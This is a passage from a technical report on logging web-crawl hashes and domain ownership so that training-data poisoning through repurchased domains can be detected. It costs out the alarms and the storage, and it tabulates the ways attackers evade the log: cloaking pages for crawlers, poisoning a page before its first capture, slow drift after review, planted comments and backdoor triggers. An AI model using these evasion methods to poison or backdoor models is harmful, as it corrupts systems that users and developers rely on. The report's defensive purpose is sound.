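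A new owner is much rarer. Infoblox counted an average of 50,400 re-registrations a day under generic endings in the first half of 2026. DNIB's figures imply about 253 million registered names under those endings, so around 0.6% changed hands this way each month. An owner change is therefore about 170 times as likely under such an attack as without one (1 ÷ 0.006). For text pages, nearly all the signal comes from the ownership log.

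Images are different because a photograph at a fixed address has little reason to change, although the 4.1 million domains seem to contradict this. The number of changed images in LAION-400M rose only from 175 million in April to 183 million in August, an increase of 2% of the dataset in four months. Much of the earlier difference may therefore have come from how LAION and the researchers downloaded and processed the images. If a monitor processes images the same way every time, a mismatch is probably good evidence that the picture changed. A user of a link-list dataset also has no need for a newer picture, since the caption describes the old one.

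For text, the content comparison is still useful after an owner change. It clears a domain whose old owner re-registered it and restored the same pages, and it identifies the pages a reviewer needs to read.

### How many alarms a monthly crawl would raise

The February 2026 crawl covered 37.1 million registered domains (Foppiano, Vaughan and Dalhuijsen, *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The number varies from month to month and was 33.9 million in May (Common Crawl, *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). The example below uses the February figure and assumes that every domain has a baseline.

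It also assumes that crawled domains change hands at the general rate of 0.6% a month. The true rate could be lower, because well-linked sites may lapse less often, or higher, because Infoblox's count leaves out domains sold before deletion. Finally, with no confirmed attack to base a figure on, it assumes that one in 10,000 re-registered domains contains text meant to poison a model, or about 22 attacks a month.

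The example uses older data to estimate how many new owners publish anything worth training on. In *Panning for gold.com*, Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018) visited 375,537 re-registered domains in 2017, a month after their new owners acquired them. They found that 69.2% showed advertising or a "for sale" page, 18.1% returned errors and fewer than 10.4% had real content. Infoblox tried to find out what buyers were doing with such domains in 2026, but often could not tell from public records whether a site was in use or held for resale.

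| Filter | Share kept | Basis | Domains left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the February crawl | | Common Crawl's count | 37,100,000 |
| Re-registered within a month | 0.6% | General rate, assumed to apply | 222,600 |
| Text differs from the baseline | 95% | Assumption | 211,500 |
| Shows real content | 10.4% | 2017 measurement | 22,000 |
| Text would pass training filters | 25% | Assumption | 5,500 |

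If all 22 attacks remain among the 5,500 alarms after filtering, a reviewer would find one attack for every 250 alarms. At five minutes per domain, reviewing the alarms would take about 460 hours, or three people working full time for a month. Without the last filter, it would take eleven or twelve people. If four in five domains had a changed page, a monitor that ignored ownership and flagged all of those domains would raise about 30 million alarms.

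Even a reviewer who recognised every attack and misjudged only 1% of harmless sites would wrongly reject about 55 domains and correctly reject 22. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed attack rate. At one attack per million re-registrations, the reviewer would have to check about 25,000 domains to find one attack. At one per hundred, two in five alarms would be real.

General abuse figures give only a loose upper bound on that rate. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* reports that, by mid-May 2026, blocklists had added 10% of the generic domains registered in 2025. Those lists cover all kinds of malicious activity, and nothing suggests that more than a tiny part of it targets training data.

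The monitor should apply the "real content" filter to every page the crawler saved. Miramirkhani and colleagues classified each domain by its landing page, but an attacker could put a "for sale" notice there and poisoned articles at the domain's old page addresses.

A domain's history of abuse can help set priorities, but it makes a poor filter. In a sample of 145,087 re-registered domains, Miramirkhani and colleagues found that 19.9% of those with a malicious past turned malicious again within six months, compared with 1.2% of the others. Because the others were far more numerous, they still made up about two-thirds of the domains that turned malicious.

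Grouping alarms by buyer could save more work, because a reviewer who confirms one attack could then check the same buyer's other purchases. Miramirkhani and colleagues traced 6,838 newly malicious domains to 901 registrants, 76 of whom had acquired more than ten each. One had registered 88 of these domains, most of them on a single day. The researchers grouped domains by the registrants' email addresses, but a monitor today would need a registrant tag instead.

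### What to do with a flagged page

A laboratory can automatically apply the responses that take less effort and have reviewers inspect only the pages it particularly wants to keep.

| Response | What the corpus loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the page | The new owner's text | Excludes many honest owners |
| Use the last capture before the change | Up-to-date text | Needs a saved copy and a reliable date |
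| Hold new captures for a period | The newest text, temporarily | A patient attacker can wait |
| Send the page for inspection | Nothing, if the reviewer clears it | Staff time, and poison that looks harmless |

Dropping the flagged pages would remove only about 0.06% of the February crawl. The crawl averaged about 57 pages per domain, so the 22,000 flagged domains with real content would account for roughly 1.2 million pages. Rejecting every exact mismatch, by contrast, would discard most of the CC3M images still online.

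The losses would accumulate if a laboratory never readmitted a domain. At 0.6% a month, about 7% of domains would be excluded after a year, including some that were parked at first and later became useful sites. Exclusion would also affect new owners with ordinary uses for a domain, such as a new club that had bought a lapsed club's name. Exclusions should therefore expire or be open to appeal.

The laboratory can keep the site in its training data by rolling back to an earlier capture. It would train on the bee club's March page and ignore the June one. This works for snapshot datasets, whose archives contain both versions. With a link-list dataset, it works only if someone saved the original image. Rollback adds nothing if the corpus already contains the March page from an earlier crawl. The monitor must choose a capture that predates the earliest possible change of owner and is not an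 expiry notice.

A holding period is useful only if a person or an automated check can find the problem during that time. Unlike Wikipedia, a repurchased domain has no editors to do this, but holding its pages for a week or two would at least give late ownership records time to arrive.

A longer hold would allow time for malicious domains to be blocklisted. Miramirkhani and colleagues found that, of the re-registered domains that were eventually blocklisted, more than 60% were listed within 80 days. But an 80-day hold would delay text by almost three monthly crawls, and blocklists cover malware and fraud, which a poisoned article need not contain.

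The speed at which ordinary criminals use expired domains is also a poor guide to how long a hold should last. *Crooks Are Buying Your Expired Domains and Using Them to Deliver Malware* (Paganini, 2026) describes a group that has spent nearly $7 million on expired domains. The group had 24% of its sites running on the day it registered them, 76% within a week and 94% within two weeks. It wants visitors while the domains still have a good reputation, but a poisoner only needs to reach a later crawl and could publish harmless articles until the hold ended. Since registrations last at least a year, waiting three months would cost the poisoner nothing extra. A laboratory could counter this by delaying every new capture from a re-registered domain, however long ago the domain changed hands, but its text from those domains would always be out of date.

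Inspection should start with the words added since the baseline. Automatic similarity measures can help sort the pages. *The Off-Topic Memento Toolkit* (2018) presents software for identifying archived pages that have drifted from their collection's subject. Such pages can make up as much as 11% of the captures. This kind of tool would detect that the bee club's page had become a casino advertisement. It would probably miss an attacker who restored the club's old articles and added two paragraphs, so a high similarity score does not show that a page is safe.

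Reading the new text may not reveal poisoning either, because poison can look harmless. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force the attacker to control more sites. The same test for text would discard much of what makes small sites valuable, since the bee club may be the only source on its own hives. It would also fail if an attacker published the same claims on ten repurchased domains and nobody noticed that the domains were connected.

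### When the alarm comes after training

An ownership record may arrive late, or a reviewer may recognise an attack in October on a page that a laboratory used in July. The laboratory then has to find out whether the page reached a model, and which one. It can do so only if it kept the following records:

- the log entry number of every document, carried through text extraction and filtering;
- the entry numbers of duplicates it removed, because the surviving copy may have come from another site;
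- the final list of documents for each training run, and the models derived from that run;
- the text as the model saw it, in case the domain's owner has the archived page removed.

These records are enough to show whether a model trained on the page, but showing when it did so takes more detail. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes FG-Trac, which records how each item of data moved through preprocessing and training. It puts the records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a blockchain, so the developer can't alter them unnoticed after an alarm. Recording each use adds a small, fixed amount of work per item. Chen and colleagues tested the system on an image classifier and on a model that combines several kinds of medical data, so its overhead for a large language model is unknown.

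Once the laboratory has found the page in its training data, it can test whether the page changed the model's behavior. The flagged text may contain a backdoor's trigger, which testers would otherwise have to guess. They can prompt the model with unusual phrases from the page and compare its responses with those of a model that was not trained on the page. A negative result would not prove the model safe, because the poison could depend on a combination of pages or on a phrase that looks ordinary.

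Another approach is to estimate how much each document contributed to a suspicious output. FG-Trac does this with copies of the model saved at several points during training, also called checkpoints, though they have nothing to do with a log's signed checkpoints. For a document *d* and an output *o*, its score is:

```
score(d, o) = sum over saved models m of
              gradient(m, d) · gradient(m, o)
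```

A gradient is the direction in which an example would push the model's parameters during training. A high score means that the document and the output push the parameters in similar directions. To score every document against one output, a laboratory would need to calculate a gradient for each document with each saved model. With ten saved models, that is comparable to ten more passes through the training data. If the log raised an alarm about a site, the laboratory could score only that site's few hundred pages.

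Gradient scores may still miss the poisoned examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several methods on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned with a backdoor. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. This is promising, but the dataset was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and the researchers already had a prompt that triggered the backdoor.

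*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares ways to trace a malicious code suggestion back to the files that caused it. One method uses a language model to judge whether a group of files could be responsible, then divides the suspicious groups until only single files remain. Like the gradient methods, it starts from a reported bad output. A log alarm starts from a suspicious page, so the log could give the tracing method a short list of files to examine.

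Removing the effect of poisoning is harder than finding its source. Graf and colleagues note that poison in pretraining data may require retraining the model from scratch. Restarting from a copy saved before the first poisoned document would usually save little training, because laboratories usually shuffle their data. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first one appears on average 1/251, or about 0.4%, of the way through training.

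To repeat the run exactly without the suspect pages, a laboratory must have kept records during the original run. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) lists them: the documents in each small batch and their order, the batch's random seed and learning rate, and the point at which the model's parameters were updated. The repeat must also use the same software, hardware and number format. Any difference in behaviour can then be attributed to the missing pages. A laboratory that only wants a clean model could retrain without those pages and accept other small differences.

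For a model already in use, further fine-tuning is the cheapest repair to try. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a backdoor this way, but their examples targeted a behaviour they already knew. If the laboratory can identify the trigger and the intended response from the flagged page, it can write similar examples and block the trigger in users' requests while it tests the result. If it can identify neither, it has to choose between paying for a new training run and leaving a model in service that may contain a backdoor.

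## The malicious first crawl and other attacks the log misses

The alarm rule works only if the crawler saved a clean copy of the page before the domain changed hands. If the attacker's page is the first one the crawler saves, there is no earlier hash to compare it with, and the poisoned text becomes the baseline.

### Three domains in one log

Suppose the log opened on 1 March 2026 and an attacker acquires three domains: the bee club's, a chess club's that lapsed in 2024, and one that nobody had registered before.

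| Event | Bee club's domain | Chess club's domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest site online | 2011 to April 2026 | 2012 to 2024 | Never |
| Attacker registers the name | 1 June 2026 | 10 January 2026 | 3 February 2026 |
| Earliest logged capture | 11 March, the club's page | 11 March, the attacker's page | 11 March, the attacker's page |
| Capture in mid-June | Different hash | Same hash | Same hash |
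| Result | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

When a laboratory checks the poisoned page from either the chess club's domain or the new one, the page's hash matches the logged value, the inclusion proof is valid, and the witnesses have countersigned the checkpoint. The proofs are correct because the server did send that page in March. If the attacker later replaces the poison with harmless text, the harmless version will fail to match the logged hash, as happened with the BoltDB look-alike in Go's log.

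On the day a log opens, every page in it is a first capture. The share of first captures later falls but stays large. According to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 830.1 million of that crawl's 2.16 billion pages, or 38%, were at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 479 million out of 2.10 billion, or 23%. These figures overstate the gap, because a domain-wide alarm would still cover the many new addresses on domains already known to the crawler.

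Honest sites can leave the log without a baseline by barring the crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites with those of 493 misinformation sites. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred CCBot and other prominent AI crawlers, while fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites barred any one of them. If a newspaper that bars CCBot lets its domain lapse and the buyer lifts the ban, the first page in the log is the buyer's. Common Crawl archives robots.txt files, so a log could record those too. If a site barred the crawler, then admitted it after the domain was newly registered, that change would justify an alarm even without an earlier page.

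A false page can also appear on a domain that hasn't changed hands. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes someone who spent 20 minutes writing an article on a personal website claiming that certain technology journalists excel at eating hot dogs. The article cited a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. They probably found the page through a web search, since a day is too short to train a model, so the episode is weak evidence about training data. But the article would have appeared in a log as an ordinary new page from an established owner.

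### Older archives as a baseline

An older archive can make the chess club's case more like the bee club's. If Common Crawl saved the chess club's home page in 2019, the log's operator can hash that copy now and add the hash to the log, labelled as an import. The 2019 copy differs from the March 2026 page, and the January registration falls between them, so the rule raises an alarm.

To avoid this, an attacker has to choose a domain with no archived pages. Finding one takes some time but is free, because anyone can search the main archives. Importing Common Crawl's earlier crawls also adds no history for October's 830 million new addresses, because none of those crawls had visited them. The Internet Archive may have copies of some, but sites can block it too. Willison notes that in 2025 Reddit decided to let it save little more than the Reddit home page, after AI companies had taken Reddit's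 content from the archive.

Imported copies are also only as reliable as the archive they come from. The log can prove that a copy existed when the operator imported it in 2026, but not that the archive saved it in 2019. In early 2026, Wikipedia's editors found that archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, had altered some of its saved pages. The evidence suggests that the archive's operator did so to discredit a blogger, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. English Wikipedia, which had used the archive almost 700,000 times, then deprecated it (Mitchsavl, 2026, *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*). A forged old copy could make poison look long established, so a monitor should require matching copies from two unrelated archives before clearing a page on this basis.

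### Registration history from before the first crawl

Even without an old page, a monitor may be able to tell that a domain had an earlier owner. RDAP gives only the creation date of the current registration, which for the chess club's domain is 10 January 2026. But the public certificate logs go back to 2013, and a certificate issued for the domain in 2017 would show that someone held it before. Foster and Ayrey also looked for certificates that predated the current registration, to find ones that were still valid after an earlier registration had ended.

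Old links can also reveal that a domain was registered before. Common Crawl regularly publishes a graph of which domains link to which. The one based on its June, July and August 2026 crawls has 119.7 million domains, over three times as many as a single crawl visits, so it probably includes many that were linked to but not crawled. If a graph from 2024 contains links to a domain whose current registration dates from 2026, the name almost certainly had an earlier registration.

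A monitor could therefore flag any domain with traces older than its registration, even if the log has no baseline for that domain. Without a baseline, this alarm is weaker than the one for the bee club, because a reviewer has no earlier version to compare and has to read the whole site.

An attacker can avoid the check by buying a domain in a private sale or at a registrar's auction, which leaves the creation date unchanged. That limits the choice of names and may cost more than an ordinary registration. The attacker could also register a new name, which has no history to find. But a new name has no inherited links, and Common Crawl uses links to decide what to visit, so the crawler would probably save fewer of its pages. Nobody seems to have measured how many pages a new, unlinked site can get into a crawl. That number affects how much a repurchased domain is worth to an attacker.

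### A waiting period for new owners

A laboratory could refuse text from any domain until the same registration has lasted, say, twelve months. The chess club's domain would then be unusable until 10 January 2027. The attacker could wait out the delay by paying one renewal fee per domain. Meanwhile, the laboratory would go without text from every new site for a year, including sites about recent events that older sites may not cover.

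Like a shorter hold, the delay helps only if someone exposes the poison in time. That is plausible for hobbyists, who tend to announce what they are doing, but an attacker who wants a working backdoor has no reason to post about it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced the output of tools that feed bad data to AI crawlers, and all three sources it found in Common Crawl had been disclosed on Reddit. The study recommends that developers use such disclosures as a warning sign, since they don't depend on what a page says.

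### Content screening

Screening is the only remedy that applies equally to all three domains, because it needs no history. However, it has performed poorly against fluent but false text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested it with Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code for website operators to pass to crawlers. Three annotators checked 322 samples and found a made-up fact, a misused function or broken logic in 68% of them.

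The researchers then ran the service's output through four public filtering pipelines. They compared it with unfiltered web pages and unfiltered code from GitHub.

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain output kept | Unfiltered material kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The text comparison overstates how well the poison passes the filters, because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English. But the filters that removed Poison Fountain's text did so for reasons unrelated to its errors. Most removals came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, and that rule rejected genuine technical documentation even more often. The researchers also tested three published poisoning attacks. In every comparison, the share of poisoned documents the pipelines kept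 was within 6.4 percentage points of the share of clean originals they kept.

Using a language model as the reviewer did not solve the problem. The researchers gave six models the human annotators' checklist and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators scored 0.92 with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the annotators' labels.

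Screening works better on poison that has to be explicit, such as prompt injections, which are text meant to override a model's instructions. Common Crawl found prompt injections in a few of the 584,107 llms.txt files it examined from its July 2026 crawl. Sites publish these files for AI systems to read. Screening therefore forces an attacker to write normal-looking prose. The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues showed that prose can also be the more effective poison.

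Comparing hashes from independent crawlers, another possible remedy, is useful when a server sends different pages to different visitors, but it doesn't help against a malicious first crawl. If the new owner of the chess club's domain sends everyone the same poisoned page, ten crawlers will log ten identical hashes. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted "golden" snapshot to compare against.

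### Pages that only crawlers receive

Cloaking means sending different pages to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes its usual criminal form, in which a site identifies search engines and security scanners and shows them a harmless page, but shows people a malicious one. A poisoner would do the reverse, sending poisoned pages to the crawler and normal-looking bee club articles to people. Neither readers nor the former owner would notice a problem.

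Common Crawl runs CCBot from dedicated IP addresses so that site owners can distinguish it from impostors, but this also makes the crawler easy for an attacker to recognise.

Many sites already treat AI crawlers differently, mostly by blocking them. *Is Misinformation More Open?* requested the home pages of 2,877 reputable news sites and 576 misinformation sites, changing only the crawler's name between requests. About a quarter of each group appeared to block requests labelled ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. These refusals don't show how many sites send altered text, but *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) notes that some blocking tools send unwanted crawlers a decoy page. If a monitor using a crawler's name receives a strange page, it may therefore come from an honest owner defending the site against crawlers.

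Some owners serve bad data on purpose. Poison Fountain's developer publishes settings for common web servers that pass crawlers' requests to the service while people get the normal site. Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. IRTF's *Feeding the crawlers* (2026), a set of conference slides, also mentions a journal of invented scholarly articles meant to poison training data and search results.

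*Anti-AI in the Wild* measured how much of this material had reached Common Crawl between January and June 2026. Of eight publicly disclosed sources, three had output in the archive, in 704 captures containing 564 distinct documents:

| Source | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's feed | 14 | 14 |
| Maze run by the developer of the tarpit Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |

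The researchers also found 4,353 documents on two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine. They then searched 443 million documents in FineWeb, the filtered training corpus, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze.

This is good evidence that deliberately bad data gets into crawls, but the amounts are tiny compared with the nearly 13 billion pages in those six crawls. The tools' developers ran every source that Common Crawl captured. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list had no captures, so it is unclear how often ordinary sites feed such material to crawlers. Most of the captured text was also incoherent, and several thousand pages of assorted nonsense are much less dangerous than 250 pages that all train a model to respond the same way to a trigger.

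A log would contain little sign of Poison Fountain. The domain's owner stays the same, and Poison Fountain generates a new response to every request, so its output rarely has the same hash twice. A crawler could test for this with little effort by requesting a page twice within a few minutes. If the two texts have nothing in common, the address isn't serving an article.

### Crawling from several places

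Detecting cloaking requires fetching the page again under a different identity. Repeating the request from another country with the same crawler name is not enough, because the server can still recognise the name. The second request would need to look like it came from an ordinary browser, use an IP address unconnected with the crawler and arrive soon after the first. The second crawler could still obey robots.txt, though some site owners would object to it hiding its name.

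This visitor would not have to check every page. If it rechecks a random share *p* of all pages, and a site cloaks *n* of them, the chance of rechecking at least one cloaked page is:

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Rechecking 1% of the October crawl would take 21.6 million extra requests and have a 92% chance of including at least one page from a cloaked site of 250 pages. If the attacker spread those pages evenly over ten sites, each site would have a 22% chance of being checked, but the chance of checking at least one of them would still be 92%.

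Telling a cloaked page from an innocent mismatch is harder. Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (Thom Vaughan, 2026) describes a test of the top million web hosts from five machines in Amsterdam, New York, San Francisco, Singapore and Santa Clara. The test measured whether hosts could be reached over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, and did not compare page content. Even so, 5,530 hosts answered some machines but not others. One US government medical site answered every machine except the one in New York, probably because a firewall blocked that data centre. The main site of the US telecoms regulator refused all five.

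At the same rate, about 229,000 of the October crawl's 41.4 million hosts would answer one visitor but not the other. Comparing text would add many more mismatches from adverts, local editions and login screens. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) cites earlier work showing that automated crawlers receive systematically different content from real users, and that common automation tools change what websites serve. A mismatch alone is therefore weak evidence, like a changed hash. It is more useful on a domain that recently changed owners, so the second visitor should check those domains first.

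If a second visitor comes in disguise, the attacker can't be sure who is requesting the page. But the attacker can learn more about a site's visitors over time. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* describes a way to work out which scrapers supply which chatbots by altering a site's content, even when the scrapers conceal their identity. An attacker could use the same method to serve the poison only to scrapers that supply the targeted chatbots.

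### Poison on sites that stay in honest hands

An attacker who comments on someone else's page or edits a wiki changes the page's hash but not its owner. The monitor therefore has no basis for picking that page out from the millions that changed the same month for ordinary reasons.

The archive still helps once investigators find one planted comment. They can search the saved pages for the same passage and use the log to date each appearance. They have to compare passages because comparing whole pages would fail. When Graf and colleagues added a duplicate-document filter to their simulation, it did not affect how many pages with planted comments survived, presumably because the article around each comment was different. An attacker who rewords every comment would also defeat a simple passage search.

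Developers could also remove comments when they extract a page's text. That would block most of this attack but would also remove genuine discussion, which is the main content of some sites. It would not help with wikis, where the attacker's edit is part of the article.

### An owner who waits

A patient buyer can defeat the rule even after the domain raises an alarm. Suppose the bee club's new owner restores the old articles, a reviewer clears the site in July, and the July capture becomes the new baseline. If the owner adds the poison in October, the monitor records an ordinary change, because the change of owner came before the baseline.

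Exact hashes don't help here, because most pages' hashes change between crawls anyway. Common Crawl estimates that the overlap in content hashes between two monthly crawls is so small that it is comparable to the estimate's 1% margin of error. This is partly because each crawl visits many different addresses, but frequent changes to the pages must also contribute.

The owner can also evade a comparison with the previous month's text by changing the page gradually. If the owner replaces 2% of the words each month, each capture is 98% the same as the one before it, but only about 62% of the original words remain after two years (0.98 to the power of 24). Comparing each capture with the club's last page from March 2026 would reveal this drift, so the monitor should keep that page even after a reviewer accepts a newer one. It should also keep the date of the owner change and treat large additions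 as suspicious for several years afterwards.

That makes the attacker pay for several renewals and some upkeep, but many honest new owners also rewrite a site over two years. A few added paragraphs would not look like drift. Carlini and colleagues warn of a subtler version, in which an attacker gradually makes changes that look valid to human reviewers and affect only what a machine learns from the page.

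### A crawler that logs false hashes

So far, we have assumed that the crawler accurately records what it receives. A dishonest operator, or someone who has broken into the crawler, could replace the bee club's article with poisoned text before computing the hash. The archive would then match the log, and every proof would be valid.

Transparency.dev advises designers to ask who can check whether an entry is true. For a web page, only the server's operator knows what the server sent. The bee club could look up its own entries in March and object to a false one, but few small sites would do that, and a club that has disbanded will not.

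The crawler's operator can't prove that it recorded a page honestly either. Encryption on the connection lets the crawler verify that it has reached the right server, but it leaves no signature that the operator could show to anyone else. If the club and the operator disagree about what a page contained, the log can't show which of them is right.

The best remedy here is a second, independent crawler. If two organisations save the same page within minutes of each other and log their hashes separately, an attacker has to compromise both. The two should compare extracted text as well as exact hashes, because something as minor as a visitor counter would give honest copies different hashes. A single disagreement would prove nothing, but a crawler that often disagreed with several others on otherwise stable pages would stand out.

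### Crawls that nobody logs

Large AI companies collect many pages with their own crawlers, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that the companies do not publish what these crawlers fetch or store. Cloudflare, whose network carries over 16% of global internet traffic, reported that requests from OpenAI's GPTBot rose by 147% and those from Meta's crawler by 843% between July 2024 and July 2025 (*Towards an Agent-First Web*, 2026). It also reported that 79% of AI crawlers' requests in July 2025 were for collecting training data, up from 72% a year earlier (*terms.txt*, 2026).

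An attacker who controls a page can combine this gap with cloaking. The server sends CCBot the club's old article and GPTBot the poisoned one. The public log then contains only harmless captures, which would falsely reassure a laboratory that looked up the address. Before using a page from its own crawl, a laboratory should compare its copy with the logged one. If Common Crawl visited at about the same time and got a very different text, the page needs a closer look.

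The ownership log is more useful to private crawlers, because a change of registrant affects every visitor. A laboratory with its own archive can run the alarm rule on its own captures and the public ownership records without revealing which pages it has. Outsiders still could not check that it did so, because even a published tree like the one Meiklejohn and colleagues propose could leave pages out.

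### Text rewritten after logging

If a developer has a language model rewrite web pages before training, the new model's training text won't match any logged hash. The log ends before this step, so it can't expose tampering with the rewriting model or the files it produces. Signed records like those in Atlas can't show that the rewritten text means the same as the original.

Rewriting also makes it harder to clean up after an alarm. The planted claims that survive are worded differently, so searching the training data for the original sentences would miss them. The developer would have to find them using the log entry numbers kept with each document.

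### Attacks and the signals they leave

In the table below, "prevented" means an automatic check rejects the altered content before training. "Detectable afterwards" means the log holds dated evidence, but someone has to look for it and recognise it. "Invisible" means the log entries look the same as an honest site's.

| Attack | Signal in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an image's domain and replacing the image after its hash was logged | Both | Prevented, if users reject mismatches |
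| Altering an archive after logging | Content hash | Prevented, if users check their copies |
| Buying a lapsed domain and changing a page that has a baseline | Both | Detectable afterwards |
| Buying a domain privately and changing its pages | Content hash | Detectable afterwards, once someone suspects the page |
| Adding comments or edits to an honest site | Content hash | Detectable afterwards, once someone finds the text |
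| Changing pages slowly after a reviewer has cleared the new owner | Content hash, with an old owner change | Detectable afterwards, if the monitor kept the original baseline |
| Buying a lapsed domain before its first logged capture | Owner change, if older records reveal it | Detectable afterwards with those records, otherwise invisible |
| Filling a new domain with poison from the start | Neither | Invisible |
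| Sending poison only to the logged crawler from its first visit | Neither | Invisible without a second, disguised visitor |
| Sending poison only to a private crawler | Neither | Invisible in the public log |
| Logging the hash of a page that the server never sent | Neither | Invisible without a second crawler |
| Tampering with text during rewriting | Neither | Invisible |

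## What the log would cost and who would run it

Running the log would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, much less than paying people to review its alarms. Getting crawlers and AI developers to take part would be harder. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, and nobody has comparable power over training data.

### Storage for a month of pages

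The October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so storing one hash per page would take 69 GB. A Merkle tree has nearly as many hashes above the bottom level as on it, so storing every hash in the tree would take about 138 GB. Publishing the tree as tiles avoids almost all of that extra space.

Monitors also need the records behind the hashes. At 200 bytes per page, these would take up another 432 GB. Each 200-byte record has room for a body hash, a text hash, a web address of about 100 characters and several numbers in compact form. The bee club's example entry, written as readable text with full-length hashes, would be about 530 bytes. If every record were that long, the crawl's records would fill 1.1 TB before compression.

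Judging by Common Crawl's existing index, 200 bytes per log entry is a reasonable estimate. According to Foppiano and colleagues, one version of the index for February's 2.1 billion pages takes up 0.19 TiB compressed, or about 100 bytes per page. A log entry would be longer because it contains two SHA-256 hashes, which hardly compress.

The table compares this design with a log of archive files, assuming that October's crawl has 100,000 of them, like February's and August's.

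| For one monthly crawl | One entry per page | One entry per archive file |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2.16 billion | 100,000 |
| Hashes alone (32 bytes each) | 69 GB | 3.2 MB |
| Every hash in the tree | 138 GB | 6.4 MB |
| Records of 200 bytes | 432 GB | 20 MB |
| Average rate over 30 days | 833 a second | One every 26 seconds |

The compromise design logs one root for the page records in each archive file. It has the low entry rate in the right-hand column but saves little storage, because the operator still has to publish all the page records.

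The average rate also applies only if the operator spreads the work over a month. Paris and colleagues report that Common Crawl collected its August crawl in two weeks, from the 7th to the 20th. Logging those pages as they arrived would have required about 1,770 entries a second. *Introducing TesseraCT*, published on transparency.dev by Google's log developers, describes software that might handle this rate. The developers put the load on existing certificate logs at about 300 submissions a second. Their test logs on Google's cloud accepted up to 1,700 a second, and a local installation reached 10,000. A crawl log could therefore accept an entry for every page, especially if it queued the records during those two weeks.

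The crawler also has to compute the hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed a 1 TB file in 800 seconds on a cloud machine with 128 virtual processors. At that speed, hashing the 371 TiB of uncompressed content in the October crawl would take just under four days. The crawler could avoid reading the data back from disk by hashing each page as it arrived.

### What certificate logs cost

The largest six-month section of any certificate log already has almost as many entries as one monthly crawl has pages. Valsorda, in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, reports that it had reached 1.93 billion entries by June 2026. His company, Geomys, runs a static log called Tuscolo, which in June 2026 took up 314 GiB after compression and sent out 400 to 800 megabits per second.

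Valsorda puts the cost of this log at $10,000 a year, including hardware, data centre space and bandwidth. He says a single server with four processor cores and 2 GB of memory would be enough. Chrome's 99% availability rule allows almost 22 hours of downtime every three months, so one person working office hours could probably meet it. Valsorda designed the static format and wants more organisations to adopt it, but he also publishes live measurements from Tuscolo, which show that his original hardware estimates were too high.

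The older design cost Let's Encrypt nearly a million dollars a year, which Aas attributes mainly to its use of relational databases. That bill covered several logs on rented cloud servers, so the new format alone does not account for the hundredfold difference. Let's Encrypt expects that its own static logs may cost more than Valsorda's, but still far less than its old ones.

The traffic from a crawl log would depend on how many people read it. A monitor that downloaded all of one month's records and hashes would receive about 500 GB, or an average of 1.5 Mbps over the month. A hundred monitors would use about 155 Mbps, less than half of Tuscolo's lowest figure.

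A crawl log would grow faster than a certificate log because it could not discard old entries. Valsorda estimates that a certificate log will need at most 2.75 TB if the operator deletes each section a month after its certificates expire. Without compression, a crawl log would add about 6 TB a year and reach 60 TB after ten years. That is still less than the compressed page archive from August 2026 alone, which takes up about 93 TB, so an organisation that can afford to store the pages can also afford to store the log.

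Valsorda also warns that ordinary backups are useless for a certificate log, because restoring one would return the log to an earlier state and lose certificates its operator had promised to keep. A crawl log could recover more easily if Common Crawl kept its own copy of the records in their original order, because anyone could rebuild the same tree from that copy and check it against a witnessed checkpoint.

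If three independent organisations each ran a log that cost as much as Tuscolo, they would spend a total of $30,000 a year, plus the cost of the extra disks.

### Monitoring, review and discarded pages

That money does not pay for anyone to monitor the log. A monitor must store the baseline hash of every address, and each of Common Crawl's monthly crawls in 2026 has added roughly 500 to 800 million new addresses. At 700 million a month and 40 bytes per address, the monitor's list would grow by about 340 GB a year, which an ordinary server can hold.

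The monitor must then fetch the saved pages of every domain that changed hands. In the earlier example based on the February crawl, 222,600 domains were re-registered in a month, with an average of 57 pages each. An average page takes up about 44 KB in the compressed archive, so the old and new versions of all those pages would come to about 1.1 TB a month, a modest amount for a laboratory that already downloads whole crawls.

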